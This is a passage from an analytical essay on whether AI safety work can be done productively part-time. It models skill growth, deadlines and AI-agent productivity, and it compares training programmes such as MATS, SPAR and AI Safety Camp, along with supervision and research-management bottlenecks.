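If skill grows by 5% per full-time year, ten people who each give 10% of their time produce just over a third as much over 40 years as one full-time person. Over three years, the full-time person produces 1 + 1.05 + 1.05², or about 3.15 units. Each part-time person puts in 0.3 of a full-time year and is still a beginner at the end, so the ten together produce 3.0. The table shows what share of full-time value one part-time person produces under the same assumptions.

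| Time until the deadline | Working 10% of full-time | Working half-time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 9.5% | 48% |
| 10 years | 8.0% | 44% |
| 40 years | 3.6% | 27% |

Even if skill grew by 14.5% a year, the rate implied by Xu's guess, the ten people would produce 87% as much as the full-time person over three years.

Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that it arrives and later work stops counting. Over 40 years, the ten people's expected output is then 62% of the full-time person's, compared with 36% if it never arrives. So even an uncertain deadline considerably weakens the learning argument.

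A deadline doesn't reduce weekly overheads or the effort of coordinating ten volunteers, and it makes the time spent on one-off tasks, such as learning the field, matter more. Suppose a newcomer needs six months of full-time study before producing anything useful. Someone who starts full-time has two and a half useful years left before a three-year deadline. Someone who starts half-time studies for a year and then does two years of half-time work, which is 40% as much. Over a 40-year career the figure would be 49%. A person giving 10% of their time would need five years to finish studying, so they would still be studying at the deadline. Short deadlines therefore make part-time work look better for people who already know the field and worse for people who are new to it.

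Slow projects may also miss the deadline. A project that takes two years full-time takes four years half-time, so with three years left, only the full-time researcher would finish it. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a forum post, argues that unfinished work can still be useful, because future AI systems could continue it, and people can more easily direct those systems towards ideas that somebody has already developed.

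One commenter guessed that short deadlines would still make such research about ten times less useful, because the same hours could go into testing existing AI systems or into policy. Another warned that AI agents might never take up the research unless the people who control them found it credible. A half-time researcher on a long project has good reason to publish partial results early, in a form that a stranger or an AI system could continue.

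### Sprinting or steady work

A short deadline also seems to favour working very long weeks. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, Anna Salamon (2022) suggests that, before giving up sleep, exercise or friends for the sake of AI safety, people consider, among other things, how long the emergency will last. Skipping sleep may help someone who has five hours to deal with a problem, but not someone who has a year.

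The other is whether people know what to do. Someone who must pay the mortgage or lose their home can sensibly work long hours at a dull job. But when nobody has a reliable plan, a person's general skills and energy are probably worth more than whatever they would gain by using them up. Salamon thought AI safety had no reliable plan, and her conclusion depended more on this than on when powerful AI would arrive.

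In the discussion below the essay, she accepted that people working 60 hours a week would probably produce more than people working 35 if everything depended on one engineering project lasting a year or two. But AI safety has no single project that matters most, and some projects are short of managers. Staff also get better at their work, so a project will benefit from having experienced people two years later. Researchers have to notice when their work has stopped making sense, and she thought people averaging 35 hours a week were more likely to do so than people averaging 60. She had no objection to brief sprints or to experimenting with long hours.

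People can easily misjudge a deadline, as she did herself. In 2009 she told herself that she needed to work hard for only five or perhaps ten years, because after that she would be a negligible part of the field. In 2022 she still didn't think her part was negligible.

The length of the deadline can determine whether working very long weeks increases total output. Suppose such weeks raise someone's output by 30%, but after two years they burn out and produce nothing for a year. If the deadline is two years away, they produce the equivalent of 2.6 years of normal work instead of 2. If it is three years away, they produce 2.6 instead of 3.

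Salamon based her argument on experience rather than data, and in 2022 she thought powerful AI was probably more than five years away. Someone who now expects it within two years has more reason to work very long hours, provided they have a well-defined and clearly worthwhile task. A shorter deadline doesn't make working to exhaustion more useful for a researcher who is still looking for the right problem.

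### Two models of AI assistance

Agents could add a fixed amount of output, however many hours the researcher works, or they could multiply the value of each hour. Let a full-time researcher's value without agents be 1, and let k be the fixed amount that agents add. Someone who works a share s of a full week then captures:

share of value captured = (s^b + k) / (1 + k)

If agents instead multiply everything by m, then m cancels out and the share is still s^b. With b at 1, a half-time researcher would get these results:

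| Full-time value with agents | Half-time share if agents add a fixed amount | Half-time share if agents multiply hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 4 | 88% | 50% |

In the fixed model, going half-time reduces output by 0.5 units, the same as without agents. In the multiplying model, a half-time researcher produces the same share of a full-time researcher's output as without agents, but the loss in units grows with the agents' ability. When agents make a full-time researcher four times as productive, going half-time reduces output by 2 units.

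The fixed model fits agents that work while the researcher is away. In an article from Google DeepMind, the computational biologist Natasha Latysheva expects scientists to start the day by reviewing experiments that agents ran overnight, though she says agents aren't fully reliable yet. Suppose a researcher starts one run at the end of each working day, the run does eight hours' worth of work, and checking it takes an hour. A full-time researcher then gets 75 hours' worth of work a week, 35 from their own time and 40 from the agents. Someone who works five mornings gets 55 hours' worth, or 73% as much. Someone who works two and a half days starts only three runs and gets 41, or 55%. Agents are therefore another reason for a half-time researcher to choose short days, unless colleagues need the researcher there for full days.

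The multiplying model is more realistic when agents can produce more than anyone has time to check. If a researcher can approve four hours' worth of work in an hour of checking, and there is always more waiting, then someone who spends half as many hours checking approves half as much work, even if the agents run all night.

Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. This figure could support the fixed model, although leading work is not the same as doing it without people. If agents produced 26% of the value however long people worked, halving everyone's hours would leave 63% of the value.

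Other evidence also suggests that checking is the limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data on 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Individual developers kept their gains, but review time, the number of bugs and the incident rate all grew several times faster than those gains. Better AI reviewers may ease the constraint. According to The Decoder, Anthropic found that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

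Agents can also reduce fixed overhead. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT, found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's research messages. If AI cut weekly overhead from 10 hours to 5 for everyone, a half-time researcher would have 43% as much research time as a full-time researcher, up from 33%. This is probably the clearest way AI helps part-time researchers catch up.

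### More output and more value

The largest productivity figures are for the amount of code written. Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to a filing for the company's stock market listing, as reported by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026). In the third quarter, engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

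Research has sped up far less. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes a company report from August, which put the gain from AI at less than a doubling of research speed. The two figures have different starting points, but a gap of this size is what you would expect if AI speeds up only part of the work. If a task takes up a share p of a project and AI makes it m times as fast, then:

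speed-up of the whole project = 1 / (1 − p + p/m)

If writing code took half the time and became 45 times as fast, the whole project would be only 1.96 times as fast.

Randomised trials have found smaller effects, though the AI tools they tested are already out of date. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked experienced programmers to list their tasks and then chose at random which ones they could use AI for. In the first trial, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. In a second trial, begun that August, they took 18% less time for ten programmers from the first trial and 4% less for 47 new ones, but either reduction could be due to chance.

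METR thinks the true gain was larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some of their tasks for the same reason. People who used agents also found it hard to report their hours, because they did other work while they waited. A study of part-time researchers would have the same problem if the researchers checked on their agents during another job.

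METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 to separate AI's effect on the value of their work from its effect on their speed. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for things they would otherwise skip, such as a nice dashboard for their data. Even the value figures may be too high, since participants in METR's first trial overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points.

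The same problem appeared when METR (2026) analysed how seven of its own staff used a coding agent. It estimated that they finished the tasks they used the agent for 1.5 to 13 times as fast, but treated this as a rough upper limit on their real gain. The person with the largest saving also tended to run the most agents at once. Running many agents may be efficient, or it may be a new form of task juggling in which the extra agents do less important work.

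METR gives the example of someone who spends four hours a day working with agents, at four times the normal speed, and four hours in meetings. They do 20 hours' worth of work in eight hours, or 2.5 times as much as normal. If they cut two hours of meetings, they would still do 18 hours' worth, or 90%. If they cut two hours with the agents instead, they would do only 12, or 60%. A researcher who goes part-time but keeps every meeting could therefore lose far more than they would have without agents, assuming that the agents' work is as valuable as it looks.

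Scientists in other fields also report that AI saves them a lot of time. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) found an average saving of nearly seven hours a week, most of which the scientists put back into research. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, adds that 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking the results. The survey covered 637 scientists from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

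It also found that 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. This somewhat supports the objection that researchers never run out of good work, but the study didn't measure how good the hypotheses were. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that about half of the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. In a field that depends on finding the right problem, many more safe projects could add very little value.

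There appears to be no study comparing part-time and full-time users of AI, and the seven-hour average doesn't show which model is right. A half-time researcher who also saved seven hours would have the equivalent of 27 hours to a full-time researcher's 47, or 57%. If they saved half as much, they would stay at 50%.

### Experience and judgment

AI agents also change whose hours are worth most. MATS Research, which runs a training programme for AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They said senior engineers use agents much more effectively than junior ones because they notice and correct badly designed code. Junior engineers often accept it, and someone has to rewrite it later. Organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people for technical work and more people who can choose good research directions,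 judge results and direct AI systems.

Earlier trials found the opposite. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites a trial with 4,867 developers in which AI raised output by 26% on average, mostly among junior staff. But *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes that such studies tested older tools, which completed lines of code or answered questions. Those tools could supply knowledge that a junior developer lacked, while agents produce whole pieces of work that someone must judge. The MATS interviews record impressions, not measurements, and MATS has not formally checked how well its 2024 report on hiring needs held up.

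If the managers are right, an experienced half-time researcher may now be a better choice than a full-time beginner. Suppose the experienced researcher works 20 hours a week and produces 2 units an hour, while the beginner works 40 hours and produces 1 unit an hour, so each produces 40 units a week. If agents triple the experienced researcher's output and raise the beginner's by half, the experienced researcher produces 120 units a week and the beginner 60. But beginners still have to acquire that judgment, and those who work part-time will probably take longer.

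Improving tools also affect when an hour is worth most. Respondents to METR's survey estimated that AI doubled the value of their work in March 2026, and expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable with AI as without it a year later. On those figures, an hour would be worth 25% more in 2027 than in 2026, and unlike skill from practice, this gain would go to part-time and full-time researchers alike. One commenter on the post about unfinished research suggested delaying projects that need a lot of engineering until better tools make that work easier. A researcher with only ten hours a week could spend them now on choosing a question and working out how to test it, and leave most of the coding for later.

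## Recruiting and training people part-time

For the same effort, field-builders can recruit many people who each give AI safety a few hours a week, or a few who make it their career. They also have to choose between training newcomers part-time and paying them to train full-time.

### Many casual recruits or a few committed ones

Around 2016, people in effective altruism debated whether the movement needed more casual members or more committed ones. One participant reduced the question to two ratios:

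advantage of recruiting committed people = value ratio / difficulty ratio

The value ratio is how many times as much good a committed person does as a casual one. The difficulty ratio is how many times as much effort it takes to recruit them. If a committed person does ten times as much good and takes four times as much effort to recruit, a recruiter does 2.5 times as much good with the same effort by looking for committed people instead of casual ones.

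Nobody had measured the value ratio or the difficulty ratio, and the debaters disagreed widely about the value ratio. One guessed 3 to 6. The participant who proposed the formula preferred 10 to 100, pointing out that someone who doubles their income, donates twice as large a share of it and finds a charity twice as good does eight times as much good. With a difficulty ratio of 4, the advantage is between 0.75 and 1.5 on the lower guess and between 2.5 and 25 on the higher one. The participant who made the lower guess then called it vague and raised it to 10, 20 or more.

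These guesses were largely about donations, which vary far more from person to person than working hours do. For research, the formula for the share of value captured gives a narrower range. A full-time researcher produces 5 times as much as someone who gives a tenth of their time if b is 0.7, 10 times if b is 1, and 20 times if b is 1.3.

The debaters' formula also leaves out casual recruits who later become committed. Suppose a recruit who stays casual is worth 1 unit, a committed one is worth 10, and a share c of casual recruits become committed. Casual recruits are then worth 1 + 9c units on average. If committed people are still four times as hard to recruit directly, the two strategies are equally good when c is one in six. If c is between 5% and 10%, recruiting committed people directly is 1.3 to 1.7 times as good.

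### What the programmes offer

The largest part-time programme is SPAR, in which newcomers work remotely on three-month projects with experienced researchers. Kairos, the non-profit that runs it, says participants typically commit 5 to 20 hours a week. AI Safety Camp is also part-time and online, and puts people into project teams. MATS is the best-known full-time fellowship.

| Programme | Time | People per round | Applicants accepted | Spending per person |
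|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | 5–20 hours a week for three months | over 500 | over 8% | low, but no exact figure |
| AI Safety Camp | part-time | 130 in 2024 | about 80% in 2018 | roughly $600–3,000 |
| MATS | full-time for 12 weeks | about 120 | about 5% | over $43,000 |

A SPAR participant works 65 to 260 hours, compared with about 480 for a MATS fellow on a 40-hour week. SPAR accepts working professionals as well as students and does not require research experience. But it has become much harder to get into. Kairos reports 6,000 applications for the latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier.

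MATS offers fellows a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 for computing, and free housing and food, so a fellow who uses the whole computing allowance costs MATS over $43,000 before housing, food, and staff. After the 12-week program, fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of those who applied in recent rounds got one, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. By early 2026, MATS had trained 446 fellows, who had co-authored more than 150 papers.

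Other full-time programmes are harder to compare. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the field's hiring needs in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), spent six months in the Astra Fellowship's field-building track. Żurek credits it with providing a mentor and many useful connections, and can't imagine becoming a field-builder from outside the community without something similar. Granted AI's *The AI Alignment Funding Boom* reports that over 80% of the first group of Anthropic Fellows produced publishable papers and more than 40% later joined Anthropic full-time. The figures are impressive, but Anthropic presumably chose fellows it might want to employ.

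Introductory courses and weekend hackathons take less time, and the evidence for them is weaker. BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, advertises that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, an audit of 17 programmes, found no definition of an impactful role and no statement of how many graduates the percentage covers. The audit also included Apart Research, which runs weekend hackathons and had published no comparison with people who did not take part. A weekend is long enough for someone to find out whether they enjoy the work, but a good result is only weak evidence that they could sustain a project for six months.

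### How many researchers a part-time camp adds

The organisers of AI Safety Camp paid Arb Research, a consultancy, $10,000 to assess the camp. Both of Arb's directors had taken part in it, although the main investigator, Sam Holton, had not. Holton and Yagudin tried to estimate how many participants became AI safety researchers because of the camp.

Holton and Yagudin looked up 101 people from three editions of the camp, all held online. Twenty-one had no publications before the camp and at least one on AI or AI safety afterwards, not counting work that came from their camp project. Holton and Yagudin then excluded those who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, whose careers the camp had plausibly changed. With such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 4% and 15%.

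They also surveyed all past participants, but only 24 of 249 replied. Four said the camp had been pivotal, which is 17% of those who replied but only 1.6% of all participants if nobody else would have said so. Holton and Yagudin estimated, with 70% confidence, that the camp had been pivotal for 5% to 10% of participants.

The cost then follows from:

cost per new researcher = yearly budget / (participants × share who become researchers)

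With 100 participants and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, each new researcher costs between $6,000 and $60,000. Holton and Yagudin's middle estimates are $12,000 and $30,000. If the true rate of new researchers per participant were 1.6%, the range would be about $38,000 to $190,000. For comparison, a fund that pays people to retrain for AI safety gave them an average of $53,000 a year.

This leaves out the participants' unpaid time, so it understates the resources a part-time programme uses. Suppose each participant gives the camp 100 hours. At a rate of 5% to 10%, the camp uses 1,000 to 2,000 hours of their time for each researcher it adds, or six months to a year of full-time work. That time isn't all lost, since some of it produces useful research and most participants presumably learn something.

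Ryan Kidd of MATS had a different objection. Holton and Yagudin had compared the cost of creating a researcher with the cost of paying an existing one for a year, but Kidd thought the real limit was the supply of people who could supervise newcomers. An organiser of the camp replied that it accepts less experienced project leaders than MATS does, which lets it take many more people. The drawback is that some of these leaders are learning to run a project at the same time as everyone else.

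### Why 80% and 8% are not comparable

MATS has said that 80% of its alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety, and its newer figure is 75% of those who finished before 2026. These figures count everyone who now works in the field, while the camp's 5% to 10% counts only people who would not have entered it otherwise. The roughly tenfold gap therefore doesn't show that full-time training is ten times as effective.

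The closest equivalent figure for the camp is 71%, the share of its survey respondents (17 of 24) who worked on AI safety or had a side project in it. That figure overstates the camp's success, because it includes side projects and successful participants were probably more likely to reply. Żurek doubts that fellowships in general do better than 80%, and expects short or remote ones to do worse.

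No such comparison figure exists for Kairos, but it has counted about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after one of its programmes. Kairos' job advert *Head of SPAR* gives the number of people trained as more than 1,000, so the share is at most about 8%. Many of the people trained are still students, and Kairos deliberately counted conservatively.

Full-time fellowships also choose people who were already likely to succeed. Żurek found in unpublished research that many accept under 3% of applicants. MATS is slightly less selective, with about 2,200 applicants for 120 places in summer 2026. The share of applicants who get in somewhere is higher than these rates, because applicants usually try several programmes. If the chances were independent, someone with a 3% chance at each of ten fellowships would have a 26% chance of at least one offer. In practice, a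 strong applicant is strong everywhere, which makes the people who get in an even more unusual group.

To see how much selection could matter, suppose that 80 of every 100 MATS fellows enter the field and 70 would have done so anyway. The programme has then added 10 people, close to the camp's rate, at more than $430,000 each. If only 40 would have entered anyway, it has added 40, at about $108,000 each. Nobody knows which is nearer the truth. The audit found that none of the 17 programmes had published a comparison group, although their application records contain nearly all the information needed to construct one.

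MATS surveyed its alumni, and 78% thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. The audit criticises MATS for combining the two answers, and notes that only 46% of alumni responded. It also points out that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might well have found another way into the field.

Kidd's answer is that MATS mainly tries to speed people up. Getting ten people into research six months sooner adds five years of work. Recruiting one person who would never have joined adds ten years if that person stays for ten, but only three if powerful AI arrives in three. When time is short, full-time training may therefore be worthwhile even if nearly all participants would eventually have become researchers.

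A fellowship can also help its fellows more than it helps the field. In an analysis of a 2025 MATS survey, 32 alumni thought they had gained research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A reference benefits the field if it helps an employer find the better candidate, but not if it only decides which of two equally good candidates gets the job.

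A fairer test would compare applicants who just got in with applicants who just missed. The audit proposes using the application scores that programmes already keep and checking who works full-time on AI safety 18 months later. Small differences in score seem to mean little. In one exercise, a senior researcher looked back at early impressions of 60 junior researchers, and the two who had since done best had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". Most programmes are too small to run the test alone, so they would have to pool their data. They would also need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using the scores.

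One commenter suggested going further and allocating some MATS places by lottery among the best applicants. Someone objected in reply that there are only a few years left and every group of fellows counts. That is a reason not to accept weaker fellows, but not a reason against looking up what happened to people MATS has already rejected.

### Trying research before leaving a job

A part-time programme can be worthwhile even if few participants become researchers, because the others find out that research doesn't suit them without quitting their jobs. Suppose 100 people are considering AI safety research and it would suit 30 of them. If all 100 leave their jobs to try it for six months, the other 70 lose a combined 420 months of work.

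Now suppose they first do a three-month project in their spare time, and it correctly shows 80% of them whether they are suited to research. Of the 30 who are suited, 24 go on to try it full-time and six give up, though they would have made good researchers. Of the other 70, 14 go on to try it full-time, which reduces the total time lost by the 70 from 420 months to 84. This might be a bad trade for a field that is short of researchers, but most of the 70 would think it a good one.

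Part-time projects probably discourage some people who would succeed full-time, like the software engineer whose evening project failed for lack of time and energy. Using these projects as a test also delays the people who pass. A three-month delay takes up a twelfth of the time left before a deadline three years away, although these people can do some useful research during it.

There is some evidence from business that starting part-time works. Raffiee and Feng's *Should I Quit My Day Job?* (2014) studied Americans who became self-employed. Those who kept a job at first and went full-time later were about a third less likely to fail than those who quit straight away. Raffiee and Feng argue that founders learn about the business, and about themselves, while they still have a salary.

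Part of the difference must come from selection. People whose side business did badly had little reason to quit their job for it, so those who went full-time already had some sign that it would work. That is a good reason to test an idea before quitting, but it doesn't mean that the same business would have been more likely to survive if its founder had started more slowly.

The result applies best to independent researchers, who live on savings or short grants and can run out of money, as founders can. But they get slower and vaguer feedback than founders, who soon find out whether customers will pay. The result is less relevant to someone with an offer from a fellowship or an established organisation, since other people have already judged their work and will pay them to do more of it. Survival is also a modest standard, because a research career can last for decades without making AI any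 safer.

Some people skip the test. Kairos has seen more participants drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs to prepare for AI safety work full-time. It now thinks its most promising participants start to have an impact within 5 to 9 months, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years. These participants are roughly the top tenth of people in SPAR, so their experience is a poor guide for everyone else.

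Others stay part-time for longer than they need to. Kairos believes that short in-person workshops, each for about 30 people, are the best way it knows to move people who have already learned about AI safety into full-time work. If Kairos is right, some participants in online programmes already know enough and mainly need encouragement, or a few contacts, to switch. Someone with a job might sensibly do one part-time project, then attend a workshop during a holiday, and apply for a full-time place only if both go well.

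### People who cannot go full-time

When training is only available full-time and in person, experienced professionals have the most to give up. MATS pays a stipend of $1,600 a week and also covers housing and food. That is generous for a student, but a senior engineer may earn several times as much and would have to leave a secure job for a 12-week place, with no guarantee of another job afterwards. Someone who cares for children or a parent may be unable to spend three months in Berkeley, however large the stipend.

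Applying to fellowships also takes time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025), an applicant describes spending 22 hours on an unsuccessful application to MATS, 13 of them on questions from individual mentors. For someone who can spare ten hours a week, that is more than two weeks of research time. yeedrag adds that other fellowships ask similar questions, so applicants can reuse much of their work.

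People outside the United States and Britain face further barriers. The Anthropic programme requires permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. MATS is more open, because it pays for travel and for an American exchange visa if a fellow needs one. Policy careers can be harder to enter from abroad than technical ones, because many jobs are in Washington or Brussels and some require citizenship or a security clearance. One reader of Żurek's review complained that the few programmes open to applicants worldwide are for technical people.

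Part-time online programmes remove many of these obstacles. The camp's organiser says established academics and software engineers already take part because they can keep their jobs. But an unpaid programme mainly helps people who have free evenings. A parent with a full-time job may have none, and would gain more from a paid half-time place that replaced some of their normal work. SPAR is considering stipends for participants, which could let some of them cut back on other work.

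Attracting more applicants wouldn't necessarily improve the average fellow by much. Suppose ability follows a bell curve and a fellowship picks the best 120 of 2,200 applicants. If part-time places doubled the number of applicants without changing their average ability, the fellows' average ability would rise by about 0.3 standard deviations if selection were perfect. Żurek notes that even the best assessments predict job performance only moderately well. If the correlation between assessments and performance is 0.5, the gain falls to about 0.14 standard deviations.

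The case for part-time places is stronger when they attract people who are scarce among full-time applicants. Fellowships already turn away many promising students, but they get far fewer applicants who have spent 15 years running teams or working in government. Some of those people would be useful at two days a week, but organisers who offer only full-time places won't find out which ones.

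## Which jobs organisations can divide

An organisation can make a job part-time at little cost if the rest of the team can carry on while the person is away. This depends mainly on four things:

- how much the person has to know about the organisation and its work, and how fast that knowledge goes out of date
- whether colleagues have to wait for the person's results or decisions
- how much of a senior colleague's time the job takes up
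- whether the work splits into separate pieces, each with a clear end

The table applies these tests to eight jobs. The entries are rough judgements about a typical version of each job, not measurements.

| Job | Context needed | Do others wait? | Supervision needed | Separate pieces? | Shortest sensible week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research lead | High | Often | Little | Few | Four days, or less with a deputy |
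| Experimental researcher | Moderate | Depends on the project | A lot for beginners | Often | Half-time, if experienced |
| Mentor | Moderate | Sometimes | None | Yes, by mentee | A few hours |
| Research manager | Moderate | Sometimes | Little | Yes, by group | Half-time |
| Adviser | High, but lasting | Rarely | None | Yes | An hour or two |
| Grant reviewer | Moderate | Near deadlines | Little | Yes, by application | A few hours |
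| Head of operations | High | Often | Little | Few | Full-time, unless the organisation is very small |
| Policy advocate | High, and soon out of date | Often | Little | Only the writing | Full-time |

Two people in the same team can get very different answers about whether their jobs can be divided. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In June 2026 it advertised for two kinds of researcher under the title *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*. The scientists design and analyse experiments, while the engineers build tools that the whole team relies on.

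Suppose an engineer works only on Mondays and Tuesdays, and a shared tool breaks on Wednesday morning. If four colleagues each lose half their time until the following Monday, the team loses 48 hours of work, three times the engineer's weekly hours. A scientist with the same schedule who is analysing their own data holds nobody up. The team could avoid most of the loss by teaching a second person to repair the tool.

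### Supervision

Many safety organisations have more promising applicants than people to supervise them. In the 23 interviews that MATS Research carried out in late 2025, a shortage of senior supervisors was a major limit on technical organisations, even those with money to hire. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality suffers, so organisations chose people who needed very little supervision, usually experienced researchers who could set their own direction.

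BlueDot heard much the same from more than ten hiring managers, who mainly wanted people able to lead work independently from the start. BlueDot used this finding to promote its introductory course, but a provider of such courses has little reason to invent a demand for experienced people.

Part-time beginners make the shortage of supervision worse. Suppose a junior researcher needs two hours of a senior colleague's time each week, whether the junior works 40 hours or 20. The half-timer then needs twice as much supervision per hour of research. A senior researcher with ten hours a week for supervision can support five full-timers, who do 200 hours of research between them, or five half-timers, who do 100.

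If supervision takes m hours a week, and a senior hour is worth v junior hours, then:

net value = junior's hours − v × m

If m is 2 and v is 4, a full-timer adds the equivalent of 32 hours a week and a half-timer adds 12, or 38% as much. Someone who works one day a week adds nothing, because their work is worth only as much as the supervision it requires.

Supervision is rarely this fixed. A half-timer produces half as much work to check, so the senior could meet them every two weeks instead of every week. If the half-timer misunderstands something just after a meeting, they waste at most 40 hours before the next one, the same as a full-timer with weekly meetings. The senior's time per research hour then doesn't rise. If the half-timer needs an hour and a half a week, it rises by 50%.

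This is a good reason to be careful about hiring beginners part-time, but not experienced people. Employers have trouble telling the two apart in advance, though. The managers MATS Research interviewed trusted their own experience of working with someone, or a strong reference from a colleague they knew, more than credentials, interviews or publications.

Some people thought a three-month fellowship was often too short to show whether a person could work independently. Others suggested four-week work trials, which would let organisations assess four or five times as many candidates but produce less research. A part-time trial could be a reasonable compromise. At ten hours a week, 160 hours of work takes 16 weeks instead of four, which gives the employer longer to see how the candidate manages between meetings and lets the candidate keep their job.

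A few larger organisations had enough people to supervise new staff, but internal limits on headcount stopped them from hiring. If such a limit counts people rather than hours, a half-time employee takes up a whole place.

### A few hours from a senior person

When supervision is scarce, a senior person can be very valuable for a few hours a week. Suppose each junior needs two hours of supervision a week, and produces 1 unit of value an hour with it and nothing useful without it. A senior researcher can supervise six juniors well, and produces 3 units an hour in their own research. If the senior puts supervision first, their week looks like this:

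| Senior's hours | Juniors supervised | Hours of own research | Total value | Share of full-time value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 | 28 | 324 | 100% |
| 20 | 6 | 8 | 264 | 81% |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 160 | 49% |

One day a week of supervision produces more than the 120 units the senior would produce by spending the full week on their own research. Juniors usually achieve something without supervision. If they are half as productive without it, the half-time senior adds 71% of the value of a full-time one and the one-day senior adds 39%, both still well above their share of the hours. The advantage disappears if another senior person would have supervised the same juniors anyway.

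Training programmes already work like this. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), which runs research fellowships in Massachusetts, has mentors from Harvard, MIT, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Maite's *CBAI is hiring Research Managers*. Most of these mentors presumably have full-time jobs and spend a small part of their week mentoring.

An organisation can also save senior time by dividing supervision between two people. At GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, a research manager meets each fellow every week and keeps them to their goals and timetable. A separate supervisor is mainly responsible for feedback on the fellow's work, according to GovAI's *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*. If the manager took over one of the two hours a week in the earlier example, a senior with ten hours could support ten full-time juniors instead of five.

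### Research managers

Good research managers are also hard to find. In 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), Ryan Kidd of MATS described research management as a substantial bottleneck. The job requires some knowledge of safety research, management experience and skill with people, but managers often don't need to be great researchers. Most people who want to help with AI safety would rather do research than manage it.

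Employers differ on whether research managers must work full-time. GovAI and MATS both advertise the job as full-time, with 10 to 15 fellows per manager at GovAI, according to EA Opportunities Board's *Research Manager*. CBAI advertised one full-time post and one of about 20 hours a week. For a fellowship in early 2025, Pivotal Research accepted 70% of full-time or more. EA Opportunities Board's *Research Manager, AI Governance* lists a part-time post from April 2026 that covers 8 to 14 fellows, about as many as the full-time job at GovAI.

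The difference probably comes from the manager's other tasks. Even at an hour a week each, 15 fellows would take only 15 hours. GovAI's manager also recruits supervisors, runs events and helps to choose the fellows, from nearly 20,000 applications a year for around 100 places. CBAI later filled the week in a similar way. Its *Research Manager, AI Safety* describes a post that is 70% research management, plus programme management. An employer who finds a good half-time manager could give those other tasks to someone else.

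People can also work full-time for a few months. A LessWrong post from May 2026, *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract*, recommends this to technical researchers who have some research experience but no permanent job yet. For about three months, they would manage five groups on a fellowship, each with one mentor and three or four mentees. The writer had managed six groups on one programme and was a research fellow on another.

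The main benefit to the manager is seeing how five different teams succeed or fail. Someone who joined five three-month projects one after another would need 15 months to see as many. The manager also gets to know five mentors and 15 to 20 mentees, any of whom might later recommend them for a job. But their own research stops and may lose momentum, and managing people can be emotionally draining. The writer thinks researchers should usually publish a paper as first author before they try managing.

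The post deliberately argues one side and is about what the contract does for the researcher's career, but the arrangement also makes sense for the employer. Every group on a fellowship starts at the same time, so a new manager has no history to catch up on, and the contract ends when the projects do. The same person would be much less useful in three months on an established research team, because they would leave just as they had learned how the team worked.

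### Collaborators who stay off the critical path

Someone with another full-time job can help a project a great deal if their work isn't on its critical path, the chain of tasks that determines when the project can finish. In *I should consider asymmetric part-time collaborators*, the independent researcher Andy Matuschak says he struggled to find collaborators partly because he assumed they had to be full-time. He had overlooked people who could meet one or two evenings a week. They could give regular feedback, add knowledge he lacked and help him keep up his momentum.

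Matuschak's first example is his own work with the writer Michael Nielsen on texts with built-in memory exercises. Nielsen wrote the text full-time while Matuschak thought about the project a couple of evenings a week. They made a lot of creative progress, but Matuschak doesn't consider it an ideal example because the project also depended on him for practical work.

He prefers the example of two essays that Nielsen wrote with Patrick Collison and Kanjun Qiu. Nielsen led the work and the writing. His co-authors discussed the ideas with him regularly and in depth, and researched subtopics that interested them. Because progress mostly didn't depend on them, they could do more or less as their other commitments allowed.

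The same arrangement could work well in AI safety, where many experienced people have demanding jobs. If a full-time researcher and a part-time collaborator meet for two hours twice a week, they use eight hours of their combined time. If these conversations prevent the researcher from spending even one month (160 hours) on a bad idea, they save as much time as 20 weeks of meetings take.

Linch thought it was very hard to manage volunteers who worked about four hours a week. This collaborator works no more than that, but nobody has to manage them or wait for their work. The project still needs someone who works on it full-time, so two part-time people can't both take the easier role.

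### Operations, grants and advocacy

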